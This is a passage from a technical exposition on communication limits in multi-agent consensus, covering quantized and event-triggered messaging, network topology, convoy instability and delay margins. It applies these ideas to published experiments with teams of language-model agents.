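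The agent keeps a copy of that estimate and, in each round, compares it with its own true value. If they differ by less than half the current step size *g*, the agent sends nothing. Otherwise it sends one bit, for "up" or "down", and the agent and its neighbours all move the estimate by *g* in that direction. Then every agent applies the averaging rule to the estimates, and *g* shrinks by a fixed percentage. The step size must shrink because with a fixed *g* the agents could never resolve differences much smaller than *g*.

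Let the three agents start with a shared estimate of 6 for everyone, a step size of 4 that shrinks by 10% per round, and the same averaging step of 0.25 as before. For agent 3, which starts at 12, the first five rounds are:

| Round | *g* | Message from agent 3 | Shared estimate of agent 3 | Agent 3 after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | up | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 3.60 | none | 10.00 | 10.00 |
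| 3 | 3.24 | none | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 4 | 2.92 | none | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 2.62 | down | 7.38 | 7.66 |

Agent 1 makes the same moves in the opposite direction, starting from below, and agent 2 stays at 6 and never sends anything. After 20 rounds, agent 3 has sent seven bits and is 0.11 away from the average. If the agents sent exact numbers, it would be 0.02 away, but it would have sent 20 numbers of 64 bits each, or 1,280 bits.

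When an agent averages, it uses its neighbours' estimate of its value, even though it knows the true value. This keeps the sum at 18. Li and colleagues point out that if each agent used its own true value, the sum would drift and the agents might not converge at all.

The scheme uses fewer bits but is slower. With exact numbers, the disagreement falls by 25% per round. Here, it can't shrink faster than *g* in the long run, and *g* falls by only 10% per round. If *g* shrank much faster, a single step per round would be too small for the estimate to keep up with the true value. With more bits, a message can encode several step sizes, so *g* can shrink faster. Li and colleagues prove that the agents can get as close as they like to the speed of exact averaging, but the number of bits the researchers' design needs goes to infinity as the agents approach that speed.

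The agents must also know in advance roughly how far apart they may be, so they can choose the first *g*. "One bit" slightly undercounts the communication, because saying nothing is a third possible signal, and three signals can carry up to 1.585 bits.

Sending one bit per round does not always give the most accurate result for a given amount of communication. *Source Coding Optimization for Distributed Average Consensus* (2017) reports a lower mean squared error in numerical tests than the one-bit scheme achieved with the same total communication.

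Later work extends the scheme to harder conditions. One bit is still enough with bounded message delays, according to *Distributed consensus for multiagent systems with communication delays and limited data rate* (2011). *Distributed consensus over digital networks with limited bandwidth and time-varying topologies* (2011) shows that five signal levels are enough if links fail for limited periods. The scheme in *Distributed Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems With Quantized-Observer Based Encoding-Decoding* (Li and Xie, 2012) needs two bits for agents with second-order dynamics, such as vehicles that have both a position and a velocity, when each agent can measure only part of its own state.

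*One-bit consensus of controllable linear multi-agent systems with communication noises* (2025) covers agents with much more general dynamics, whose one-bit messages are noisy. These agents can be unstable, but each has a separate control term that keeps it stable, so the messages only have to tell it about its neighbours. This is consistent with the data-rate theorem, which applies only to information that has to cross the channel. A cart that can sense its own pole's angle, for example, needs no bits from a camera. Noise slows agreement because the mean squared disagreement then falls in proportion to 1/*t*, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. In Li and colleagues' noiseless scheme, each tenfold reduction eventually takes about the same time.

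### Sending only when the prediction fails

Agent 3 was silent in 13 of its 20 rounds because its neighbours' estimate was good enough. Event-triggered messaging turns this into a general rule for deciding when to send. Suppose delivery robot A is driving along a corridor, and robot B needs to know where A is to within 2 metres. A could send its position every second. It can also do this:

1. A and B start with the same position for A, the same route and the same planned speed.
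2. Both calculate where A should be at each moment.
3. A also measures where it really is and compares this with the calculated position.
4. When the difference reaches 2 metres, A sends its true position, and both restart the calculation from there.

If A falls behind the plan by 10 centimetres per second, it sends a message every 20 seconds instead of every second. If it keeps to the plan, it sends nothing. The method works because A can reproduce B's prediction exactly, so it can calculate the error in that prediction without a message from B.

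An event-triggered design needs a guaranteed minimum gap between messages. Without one, the error could reach the threshold again immediately after a correction, and the rule would call for infinitely many messages in a finite time. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour. Khojasteh and colleagues guarantee a gap by making each message reduce the error to well below the threshold. In their design the threshold itself shrinks in proportion to e^(−σ*t*). If messages arrive instantly and each one cuts the error to at most a fraction ρ of the threshold, the next message cannot be due for at least

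−ln ρ / (*A* + σ) seconds.

With *A* = 1, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 1.5 seconds. More precise messages (a smaller ρ) make the gaps longer, and a faster-growing error makes them shorter.

The trigger can depend on performance instead of prediction error. In Tallapragada and Cortés's design, the sensor waits to send until the system's performance is about to fall below a promised level. A large prediction error may be harmless for a while, so under this rule it doesn't trigger a message by itself. For channels that limit message size, the design adds a second trigger: the sensor sends early if waiting any longer would require more bits than one message can hold. Sending more bits than necessary reduces the number needed in the next message. The design assumes that sender and receiver have synchronised clocks and update their predictions at the same moments.

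### Silence and timing

Under an event-triggered rule, silence is informative. If B hears nothing for a minute, it can conclude that A is still within 2 metres of the predicted position. This conclusion is only valid if B can rule out that a message got lost. Say A has a 30% chance of leaving the 2-metre range in any given minute, and one message in five disappears. After a silent minute, the probability that A is out of range is

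0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%,

whereas with a perfect channel it would be zero.

When the message is lost, A still restarts its calculation from the corrected position and assumes that B has done the same. From then on, A compares its true position with a prediction that B doesn't have. B's prediction may be 5 metres off while A's comparison shows no error, so A has no reason to send again. Periodic messages are less efficient, but they correct such errors because the next one arrives a second later whatever A believes. Khojasteh and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every message arrives complete, without errors and within a known time. The one-bit consensus scheme also needs a reliable link, because a neighbour would read a lost "up" as "no change". Loss also raises the minimum data rate.

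The time at which a message arrives also carries information. In the design of Khojasteh and colleagues, A sends a message exactly when the error equals the threshold, and B always knows the threshold. If the message arrives instantly, B therefore knows the size of the error before reading the message and needs only one bit to learn its direction.

In this way, a system can appear to need fewer bits than the data-rate theorem requires. With *A* = 1 and σ = 0.5, the theorem requires 2.16 bits per second, or 3.3 bits over the minimum gap of 1.5 seconds between messages. Each message contains one bit, and its timing supplies the rest. If each message cuts the error to a thousandth of the threshold, the gap grows to 4.6 seconds and the messages carry 0.22 bits per second. Khojasteh and colleagues show that without delay, any rate above zero is enough.

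The theorem still holds because it concerns all the information that reaches the controller, some of which now comes from the clock. The clock must be accurate. By their formulas, B must know the sending time to within about 64 milliseconds when messages cut the error to a tenth, and to within 0.7 milliseconds when they cut it to a thousandth.

An unpredictable delay makes a message's timing less informative. In one example, an uncorrected error grows by a factor of e^5 (about 148) per second, and timing alone provides more than enough information as long as the unknown delay stays under 86 milliseconds. At 139 milliseconds, the benefit of timing and the harm of delay cancel out, and the messages must contain the full 11.5 bits per second that the theorem requires. This break-even delay equals the time an uncorrected error takes to double.

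### Carrying the theory over to language-model agents

Nobody knows an eigenvalue for a team of coding agents, and the closest equivalent is how quickly one agent becomes uncertain about what the others have done. Kawan and Yüksel's counting argument suggests a way to think about this, because it depends only on how many situations the agent has to tell apart to act correctly.

Suppose agents A and B share ten functions, and in any hour B has a 5% chance of changing each one. After an hour of silence, A's uncertainty about which functions have changed is 2.9 bits. A would also need the new version of each changed function, perhaps 20 tokens apiece. B changes one function every two hours on average, so one short message per change would keep A fully informed. A status report every five minutes would mean 24 messages in two hours, most of them with nothing new.

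The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a minimum far below what a network link can carry. The data rate is therefore unlikely to limit coordination between language-model agents on an ordinary network. The conditions that the theory assumes are harder to meet.

Event-triggered messaging relies on the sender being able to reproduce the receiver's prediction. A language-model agent can't do this reliably, because its teammates' replies vary. A written plan could serve as the shared prediction instead. Each agent would assume that the others were following the plan, and would send a message whenever its own actions departed from it. This would work only if the agent noticed the departure and the plan were detailed enough to depart from. By analogy, Okano and Ishii's result suggests that poor predictions raise the amount of communication agents need, and that if the predictions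 are bad enough, no amount of communication makes up for them.

The theory also assumes that the receiver acts on what it learns. Ranade and Sahai analyse systems in which commands take effect unreliably. If B's corrections to the pole randomly fail half the time, then by their formula B can keep the mean squared lean bounded only if *a* is below 1.41. At *a* = 1.5 it can't, even if B always knows the lean exactly. Better encoding doesn't remove this limit, because the fault lies outside the channel. The coding agents that Khatua and colleagues observed seem to have a similar problem, since they carried on as if their partners had said nothing. Messaging such an agent more often would probably achieve little.

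### Messages triggered by confidence

One experiment with language models does use a measured probability to decide whether to send a message. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two simulated robots in photo-realistic models of homes. Each robot had three questions to answer, such as where the owner left a cushion, and knew the other's questions. The test covered 420 questions in 70 homes. A vision-language model with 13 billion parameters identified objects in the camera images, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote the messages.

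When a robot sees an object, its language model puts it in one of four categories: what the partner is looking for, likely to be near what the partner is looking for, unrelated, or too common to be a clue. The robot reports an object only if it falls in one of the first two categories and the model gives that category a high enough probability. If nothing qualifies, the robot sends no description of what it has seen.

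Language models are often overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to determine how high a model's score must be before one can trust it. The examples came from 20 other homes. Conformal prediction normally sets a threshold low enough to let the right answer through in, say, 95% of cases. *CommCP* set its thresholds at the 0.6 quantile of the example scores for the first category and the 0.82 quantile for the second. Taken literally, this lets through only the top 40% and 18% of scores, so the method seems to filter strictly rather than guarantee that it catches the right answer.

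The filter did help. The robots answered 68% of questions correctly and took 0.4 on the study's normalised time scale, while robots that explored systematically without communicating answered 65% correctly and took 0.8. Zhang and colleagues describe this as double the efficiency, but the average time to finish all questions fell by only a quarter, from 594 to 445 seconds. Robots that explored more like *CommCP*'s, but without messages, did worse than the systematic explorers, so the messages probably helped more than these figures indicate.

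Without the threshold, the robots performed about as well as those that sent no messages. In one run, a robot looking for a red bear cushion went to the wrong room because its partner's unfiltered message suggested that some dolls it had seen there might be the cushion. Reporting randomly chosen objects, with the same number per message as in the filtered version, was no better, so the messages' usefulness depended on which objects the robots reported.

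Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the robots could send messages, from one every four seconds to four per second. The success rate rose sooner with more frequent messages, but after enough exploration it was almost the same at every speed. The theory would predict this, because nothing in the homes moves and a slower link only delays the robots. A home in which people kept moving the cushions would be a better test of whether language-model agents need a minimum message rate.

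*CommCP*'s trigger also differs from the one in control theory. A robot sends information when it is confident that the information is relevant, even if its partner already knows it. An event-triggered sensor sends when the receiver's prediction has become too inaccurate. Silence is therefore much less informative in *CommCP*. It could mean that a room contains nothing useful, that the robot hasn't looked there yet, or that the cushion was in view but the model gave it a probability just below the threshold.

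## Which agents must be linked to which

The two robots in *CommCP* had only one possible link. Ten agents have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950. Every link in use takes up bandwidth and the receiver's attention. A team can usually do without most of these links, but the ones it keeps determine how fast it can agree and how far errors spread.

### The fewest links that work

Under the averaging rule, one agent can influence another only through a chain of links. If two agents never receive anything, each keeps its own value, and the others end up somewhere between those two values. Consensus therefore needs at least one agent whose information can reach all the others. If links work in both directions, the graph must be connected, which takes at least nine links for ten agents.

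The links don't all have to work at the same time. *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) studies agents that average their headings with those of whichever neighbours are in range. It proves that the headings converge if time can be divided into periods of bounded length so that the links appearing during each period, taken together, connect the whole group.

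The three agents with values 0, 6 and 12 still converge if agent 2 talks only to agent 1 in odd rounds and only to agent 3 in even rounds. When two agents talk, both adopt the average of their values. The values become 3, 3 and 12, then 3, 7.5 and 7.5, then 5.25, 5.25 and 7.5. After the first round, the gap between the highest and lowest value halves each round, although no single round connects all three agents.

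Moreau (2005), in *Stability of Multiagent Systems With Time-Dependent Communication Links*, extended the result to one-way links. Within every period of some fixed length, there must be an agent whose information can reach all the others. The fixed length matters. Suppose A holds 0, C holds 1, and B carries views between them:

1. B listens to A for three rounds and moves halfway towards A's value each time.
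2. A listens to B for one round and moves halfway towards B's value. By now B's value is almost a copy of A's own, so A moves by at most 1/16.
3. B and C do the same.
4. The cycle repeats, but B listens for four rounds each time, then five, and so on.

A's moves are at most 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, so they total at most 1/8. The same holds for C, so the two stay at least 0.75 apart forever, even though information keeps passing between them. If B always listened for three rounds, they would converge. Moreau showed that when every link works in both directions, agents converge even if the periods grow without limit.

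A link between language-model agents works only if the receiver reads the messages. For the coding agents that left about a third of their messages unread, the effect was the same as if the link had failed to deliver them.

### How the network sets the speed

How quickly a connected team agrees depends on λ2. For a ring of *n* agents, in which each hears its two neighbours, λ2 is 2 − 2 cos(360°/*n*), or 0.38 for ten agents. If all ten are linked to one another, λ2 is 10. The table compares these two ten-agent networks with a third, a ring with five extra links that join each agent to the one opposite. Every link has a weight ε of 0.05.

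| Network of ten agents | Links | λ2 | Disagreement left after one round | Rounds to cut it to a tenth | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 0.38 | 98% | 120 | 2,400 |
| Ring with five links across | 15 | 1.38 | 93% | 33 | 990 |
| All linked | 45 | 10 | 50% | 4 | 360 |

The complete network sends the most messages per round but the fewest in total, because it needs few rounds. A ring slows down quickly as it grows, because doubling its length divides λ2 by about four.

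Equal weights put the ring at a disadvantage, because an agent with only two neighbours can safely give each one more influence. At its best weight, about 0.46, the ring needs 13 rounds and 260 messages. The complete network reaches the exact average in one round, with 90 messages, at its best weight of 0.1.

If one agent can act as a hub, 18 messages are enough for ten agents to average their values. Nine agents send their values to the hub, which calculates the average and sends it back to each of them. The whole team then depends on the hub, which is a problem if agents can fail or lie.

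The position of an extra link matters as much as the number of links. When a new link joins agents *i* and *j*, λ2 rises by roughly

(*v_i* − *v_j*)²,

where *v* is the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Banerjee (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics of Semantic Drift in Clinical Multi-Agent Language Model Networks*, uses this formula to choose links between agents on opposite sides of the pattern. In the line of three agents, the slowest pattern is (−1, 0, 1) divided by √2. The formula gives a rise of 2 for a link between the outer agents, which is exactly right, as λ2 goes from 1 to 3.

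The formula is misleading for a ring, which has two equally slow patterns. For any single new link, some mixture of the two has the same value at both ends, so the link doesn't affect that mixture and λ2 stays at 0.38. A designer who adds one shortcut to a ring and measures no improvement in the speed of agreement might wrongly conclude that shortcuts don't help.

Banerjee also compares three kinds of network with 150 agents. λ2 was 10.7 when links were random, 2.2 in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links, and 0.31 in a small-world network, where most links are local and a few are shortcuts. But the random network was built with about 1,700 links and the other two had fewer than 600 each, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a network's shape from the effect of its number of links. Banerjee concludes that hubs and cliques make medical teams of language models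 unsafe, but simulated the models by adding random noise to numbers instead of having language models exchange messages. This is weak evidence of how a real team would handle a false diagnosis.

### When being connected is not enough

The agents described so far keep their values unless a message changes them. In some systems, agents drift apart by themselves, much as the pole's lean grew by a factor *a* in each step. Suppose the difference between any two of ten agents also grows by a factor *a* in each step, and each agent can measure only how far it is from its neighbours.

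As before, a round of averaging multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ελ, and the agents' own motion then multiplies it by *a*. The team holds together only if

*a* × |1 − ελ| < 1

for every nonzero eigenvalue. A small ε hardly reduces the slowest pattern, whose eigenvalue is λ2. A large ε makes the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λN, overshoot. The best compromise shrinks both patterns by the same factor, which gives the condition

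*a* < (1 + λ2/λN) / (1 − λ2/λN).

*Network Topology and Communication Data Rate for Consensusability of Discrete-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (You and Xie, 2011) proves this bound. For agents with several interacting quantities and one control input, *a* becomes the product of the growth factors above 1. The base-2 logarithm of this product is the minimum rate in the data-rate theorem, so the same instability creates the need for both bits and links.

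In the ring of ten, λN is 4 and λ2/λN is 0.095, so *a* must be below about 1.21. With the five links across, the limit rises to 1.60, and agents whose differences grow by 1.5 per step can stay together. A ring of 100 can tolerate growth of only 0.2% per step. In the complete network, all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so one weight removes every pattern at once and there is no finite limit. (Dense networks are less tolerant of delay.)

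The agents in this calculation already exchange exact numbers, so a faster channel doesn't raise the limit. But they use a simple rule, with one exchange per step and no relaying. A ring whose agents relayed messages several times per step would behave like a denser network. Agents that can measure and correct their own drift without help avoid the limit, as in the one-bit schemes for unstable agents.

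### How chains amplify disturbances

A convoy can be unstable even if each car in it is stable. Suppose each car measures only the distance to the car ahead and tries to keep it at 20 metres. When the first car slows, the second reacts slightly late, so the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, the second car has to drive more slowly than the first for a while. The third car therefore faces a larger drop in speed than the second did, and the swings in speed grow along the line.

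Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) show in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* that better tuning doesn't solve this. Because of an integral constraint, a linear controller of this kind can damp the disturbances a car passes on at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others. If each car amplifies errors at some frequency by a factor of 1.1, a 10-centimetre error at that frequency grows to 67 centimetres twenty cars later.

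One remedy is to add links from the lead car to all the others, so that it can broadcast its motion and the last car can react to the original disturbance instead of one that has been passed along nineteen times. Another remedy, which needs no extra communication, is for cars to leave a longer gap at higher speeds, so that they don't have to recover all the lost distance after slowing down.

In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2012) ask instead how far a group spreads out when small random disturbances constantly hit every agent and agents respond only to their neighbours. For agents that average their values with their neighbours' in a line or ring, the variance grows in proportion to the number of agents. In a two-dimensional grid it grows only with the logarithm of that number, and in three dimensions it stays bounded. For vehicles that measure only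 relative positions and speeds, the variance in a line grows with the cube of the number of vehicles.

Suppose each agent in the ring of ten picks up a random error of typical size 1 in every round, with ε at 0.05 as before. The agents' typical distance from the team average settles at 2.9, compared with 1.1 in the complete network. In a ring of 100, it is 9.1. But neighbours differ by about 3.1 in the smaller ring and 3.2 in the larger one, so an agent that checks only its neighbours would notice almost nothing as the far side of the ring drifted away.

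Language-model agents in a chain can also accumulate errors. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents update a small record 12 times, following fixed rules. In a chain, one agent made each update and passed the record on. In a star, four agents proposed an update and a judge combined their proposals. In a mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. Over 100 trials of each arrangement, the total error averaged 2,094 in the chain, 1,241 in the mesh and 1,184 in the star.

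The total error can grow here without any agent magnifying its predecessor's mistake, unlike in the convoy effect. Parks and Alharthi explain the result with a simpler model in which each agent adds an independent error and averaging four proposals halves it. The model predicts twice as much error in the chain as in the star, and the measured ratio was about 1.7. However, the star made five model calls per update and the chain made one. A chain that sampled each update four times and averaged the results might do just as well, which would mean the benefit came from repetition rather than the network.

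The star's weakness was its sensitivity to the starting number. When Parks and Alharthi changed that number by 15, the star's final answer moved by 444 on average, compared with 238 in the chain. They had correctly predicted how the three networks would rank on sensitivity from the communication graph alone. Their prediction for the speed of agreement was only partly right, because it put the mesh slightly ahead of the star, but disagreements shrank faster in the star. They tested only one small model on three networks, so a correct ranking could easily be luck.

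### Dense first, then sparse

A team can change its network as it works. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) proposes that agents all talk to one another while they disagree strongly, then switch to a ring for the fine adjustments.

In their example, five agents plan a piece of cloud software. Each agent describes its preferences with six numbers between 0 and 1, one of which is how strongly it favours splitting the program into separate services. In the complete network, an agent gives its own view a weight of 0.4 and each of the other four views 0.15. In the ring, it gives its own view 0.6 and each of its two neighbours' views 0.2.

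A round on the complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, multiplies disagreement by 0.25 (1 − 0.15 × 5) and uses 600 tokens. A round on the ring multiplies it by at most 0.724 (1 − 0.2 × 1.38) and uses 100 tokens. Both factors follow from the Laplacian.

The disagreement *D* is the typical distance of an agent's preferences from the team average. The program that runs the team applies three rules:

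- if *D* is above 0.1, use the complete network;
- if *D* is between 0.03 and 0.1, use the ring;
- if *D* is 0.03 or less, stop.

The budget can thus be calculated in advance. Starting from *D* = 0.3009, the complete network needs ln(0.1/0.3009) / ln 0.25 = 0.79 rounds to reach 0.1, which rounds up to one. The ring then needs at most ln(0.03/0.1) / ln 0.724 = 3.7 rounds to reach 0.03, which rounds up to four. A budget of 1,000 tokens is therefore enough. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas swap the labels of the two networks in parts of their simulation, so the table below assigns each figure to a network by its token use and contraction rate.

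| Strategy | Guaranteed limit | Simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network only | 2 rounds, 1,200 tokens | 2 rounds, 1,200 tokens |
| Ring only | 8 rounds, 800 tokens | 6 rounds, 600 tokens |
| Complete, then ring | 5 rounds, 1,000 tokens | 3 rounds, 800 tokens |

The runs did better than the limits because part of the disagreement was in a pattern that the ring removes faster than the slowest pattern. The exact numbers depend on the starting preferences. The preferences printed in the paper have a disagreement of 0.33, not 0.30. From those preferences, the ring alone would take seven rounds. Switching would take four rounds and 900 tokens, because the disagreement after three rounds would be 0.0304, just above the target.

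Switching is a compromise here, taking one more round than the complete network and 200 more tokens than the ring. It can also fail under a token limit that would be enough for the ring alone. With a limit of 650 tokens, the simulated team used 600 on one round of the complete network, had too few left for a ring round and stopped at 0.075. The ring alone would have succeeded with 600 tokens.

Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how many tokens each network uses per round. A complete round reduces disagreement by as much as 4.3 ring rounds but uses as many tokens as six, so the ring reduces disagreement more per token. But the factor of six comes partly from the assumption that messages in the complete network are three times as long. If all messages had 10 tokens, a complete round would use 200, and the complete network would finish in two rounds with 400 tokens. It would then be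 the fastest option and use the fewest tokens, so there would be no reason to switch.

Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas also ran the scheme with real language models, which had to plan an emergency medical app. The agents had conflicting roles, such as cost optimiser and security reviewer. The team switched to the ring at a disagreement of 0.2 and stopped at 0.05. The paper gives one run for each combination, with these results:

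| Model | Complete only | Ring only | Complete, then ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 rounds, 67,593 tokens | 17 rounds, 60,858 tokens | 9 rounds, 41,727 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 rounds, 94,984 tokens | 18 rounds, 88,141 tokens | 14 rounds, 92,129 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 rounds, 108,227 tokens (did not finish) | 13 rounds, 81,364 tokens | 11 rounds, 84,944 tokens |

Token counts can be compared only within a row, because the paper multiplies Gemini's by 0.75 and Claude's by 0.45 to put them on the same scale. The Claude team on the complete network used up its budget of 100,000 scaled tokens with disagreement at 0.055, just short of the target.

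Switching was clearly best for GPT-5.4-mini. For the other two models, it saved some tokens compared with the complete network but used slightly more than the ring. The table also shows that real agents lost most of the advantage that theory predicts from talking to everyone. Based on disagreement at the start and end of each run, the complete network multiplied disagreement by about 0.73 to 0.79 per round, compared with 0.25 in theory. The ring multiplied it by 0.80 to 0.85, fairly close to its theoretical 0.724.

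A complete round also cost only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as a ring round, probably because much of each prompt stays the same however many neighbours an agent has. Extra links helped much less and cost much less than in the simulation, so it isn't surprising that the total costs for Gemini and Claude were close.

The guarantee assumes that each exchange is an exact weighted average, that messages arrive without delay and that all agents take part in every round. Real agents broke the first assumption, because they received the weights as instructions and could depart from them. They were also prompted to move towards agreement in every round, and in tests without that instruction they often moved further apart. Even with the instruction, disagreement among the GPT agents rose in two late rounds on the complete network. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas suggest that agents close to agreement overreact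 when they hear from everyone, which would explain why switching helped the GPT agents most.

The researchers could not calculate the guaranteed budget before these runs because they did not know the contraction rates or how much of the budget each round would use. They worked out both afterwards for the Claude run that failed. An operator could perhaps estimate them from a few trial rounds, but the contraction rates would have to stay stable as the agents approached agreement.

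### What larger teams of language models show

The planners could settle on any compromise. Tasks that require all agents to give the same answer, or to fit in with particular neighbours, test the network more directly. AgentsNet is a benchmark of such tasks, in which agents can message only those they are linked to in a given graph. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested teams of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on it, using the same model in every network.

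In the consensus task, only the complete network succeeded consistently, and it took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents it was also the most efficient, as in the calculation for ten averaging agents. It used 2.6 million tokens. A scale-free network used 5.7 million over 11 rounds and a small-world network used 10.7 million over 15, and neither reached agreement.

Results differed for tasks that depend only on neighbours. In the colouring task, each agent must choose a colour different from its neighbours'. With 100 agents, the success rate was 98% in the small-world network and 97% in the scale-free one. In the matching task, each agent must pair off with a neighbour. With 50 agents, the success rate was only 24% in the complete network, compared with 68% in the scale-free one. Each agent in the complete network has 49 possible partners, and so many more ways to choose one who has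 already chosen someone else.

Orogat and colleagues conclude that agreement across a whole team requires all, or nearly all, of the possible links between agents. Their leader-election task, in which exactly one agent must declare itself leader, fits this conclusion poorly, because fully linked teams solved it only when they were very small. They ran each combination once.

The theory doesn't support the conclusion either. The agents had 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the largest number of links between any two agents. If every agent passed on every value it heard, each value would reach everyone within *D* rounds. A fixed rule, such as "take the smallest", would then produce agreement before the rounds ran out. Orogat and colleagues attribute the failures to clusters that cannot merge, but the network allowed them to merge. The agents apparently failed to relay what they heard or to apply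 a common rule. A complete network makes relaying unnecessary, which is a good practical reason to use one with such agents. However, a simple program that forwards values might allow a much sparser network.

More links or messages can also hurt, especially when time is short. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, placed teams in a game in which agents gather resources and make tools, and some resources need several agents at once. The agents worked without messages, through a leader, or in a chain in which each spoke in turn before anyone acted. Time spent talking counted against the limit. Teams of six had these average scores over five runs:

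| Model | No messages | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |

The leader helped the two weaker models and hurt the strongest one. Scores varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for GPT-5.4 without messages was 304), but GPT-5.4's drop in the chain is too large to be chance. Part of the reason is that the chain had time for only 21 steps of the game on average, while the silent team completed 68. The chain also scored only 1.6 points per step, compared with 9.9 for the silent team. Yang and colleagues observed that agents tended to follow whoever spoke first and were slow to move on to more valuable resources. The agents also attempted fewer tasks for which they lacked the tools, so talking did prevent some mistakes, but the chain still scored far less than the silent team.

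Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that results depended on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts in parallel, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On web browsing, teams whose agents talked directly to one another did 9% better than a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator did barely better. Teams also tended to stop improving on a single agent once that agent could solve about 45% of a task, which fits the result for GPT-5.4 in the game.

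Other researchers remove links from networks that are too dense. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune, which uses a few early exchanges to identify the links that matter least and deletes them for the rest of the work. Adding AgentPrune to existing systems reduced token use by 28% to 73%, with about the same accuracy.

These results seem to differ from those of AgentsNet, where sparse networks failed, mainly because of what the agents know. In the usual pruning tests, all agents receive the same question, so deleting a link removes an opinion but no indispensable fact. In AgentsNet, each agent starts with information that no other agent has, so when a link is missing, another agent must relay that information. A team could test which case it is in by asking whether any agent has something that the others need and cannot find elsewhere. Kim et al. and Yang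 et al. instead measured the value of the finished work, which can be high even if the agents never agree.

### Shared memory changes the network

A diagram of who messages whom can also fail to show where information goes. Suppose ten agents send messages around a ring but can all read and write one shared document. Anything one agent writes there can reach all the others in a single step. If the agents read the whole document, their network is effectively complete, and the ring's λ2 of 0.38 doesn't measure how fast they can agree. The same applies to coding agents that work in one repository.

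Orogat and colleagues excluded shared memory from their AgentsNet runs because it would have made every network equally dense. Their results therefore don't show that a sparse team with a shared document would fail to agree. Two systems with the same message diagram may also produce different results just because one has a shared log.

Shared memory reduces how much agents send but not how much they read. Each agent writes its report once instead of sending it 99 times, but if 100 agents all read one another's reports, that is still 9,900 readings per round. If they read only part of the shared document to save tokens, the network becomes sparse again, and its links depend on which parts each agent happens to open.

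The pattern of links also seems to change how teams fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, compared the types of failure in 851 records of agent teams. In pipelines, where each agent passes its work to the next, agents more often withheld information or ignored what they received. In teams with a shared message pool, they more often departed from the specification or contradicted earlier work. Most of these systems use only one kind of network, so the differences could come from the software or the tasks. Liu and colleagues report the same broad pattern in 408 further records from networks they built in a single framework.

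In one of the shared-pool teams, agents were writing a program to transfer files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and for tests of incomplete files. The tester could read this request in the pool but instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

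## How much delay coordination tolerates

The tester in that team could read the reviewer's request right away. But many agents get their information late because a link is slow, a queue is long or a model takes a minute to answer. An agent that acts on old information may correct an error that no longer exists, which creates a new error in the opposite direction.

Suppose two agents hold the values 0 and 12 and want to agree. In each round they compare values and together remove a fraction *c* of the difference. With fresh values, *c* = 1 brings them together in one round. If both values in the comparison are one round old, then

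new difference = current difference − *c* × previous difference.

| Round | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −12 | −16.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | −3 | −12 | −13.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | −3 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | −1.5 | 12 | 22.9 |

A negative number means the agent that started lower is now higher. With *c* = 1, the agents agree after one round, but they are still reacting to the old difference of 12, so they change places and then swing back and forth forever. With *c* = 1.2, the swings grow. Without delay, the agents would converge for any *c* between 0 and 2, but one round of delay halves the upper limit to 1.

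### The delay margin

Robots and vehicles often correct their positions continuously instead of in rounds. Suppose each agent moves at a speed equal to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' positions and its own, each multiplied by a link weight. At a link weight of 1 per second, an agent that sees a single neighbour 10 metres ahead moves towards it at 10 metres per second. All the positions it uses, including its own, are τ seconds old.

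The disagreement still splits into separate patterns, one for each nonzero eigenvalue λ of the Laplacian. Cepeda-Gomez (2018), in *Finding the Exact Delay Bound for Consensus of Linear Multi-Agent Systems*, uses this split to test each pattern by itself and notes that the delay does not affect the team's average. The size *z* of one pattern follows

d*z*/d*t* = −λ *z*(*t* − τ).

At the edge of stability, the pattern swings with constant strength, as in the column for *c* = 1. If *z* = cos(ω*t*), its rate of change is −ω sin(ω*t*), and the equation becomes

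ω sin(ω*t*) = λ cos(ω*t* − ωτ).

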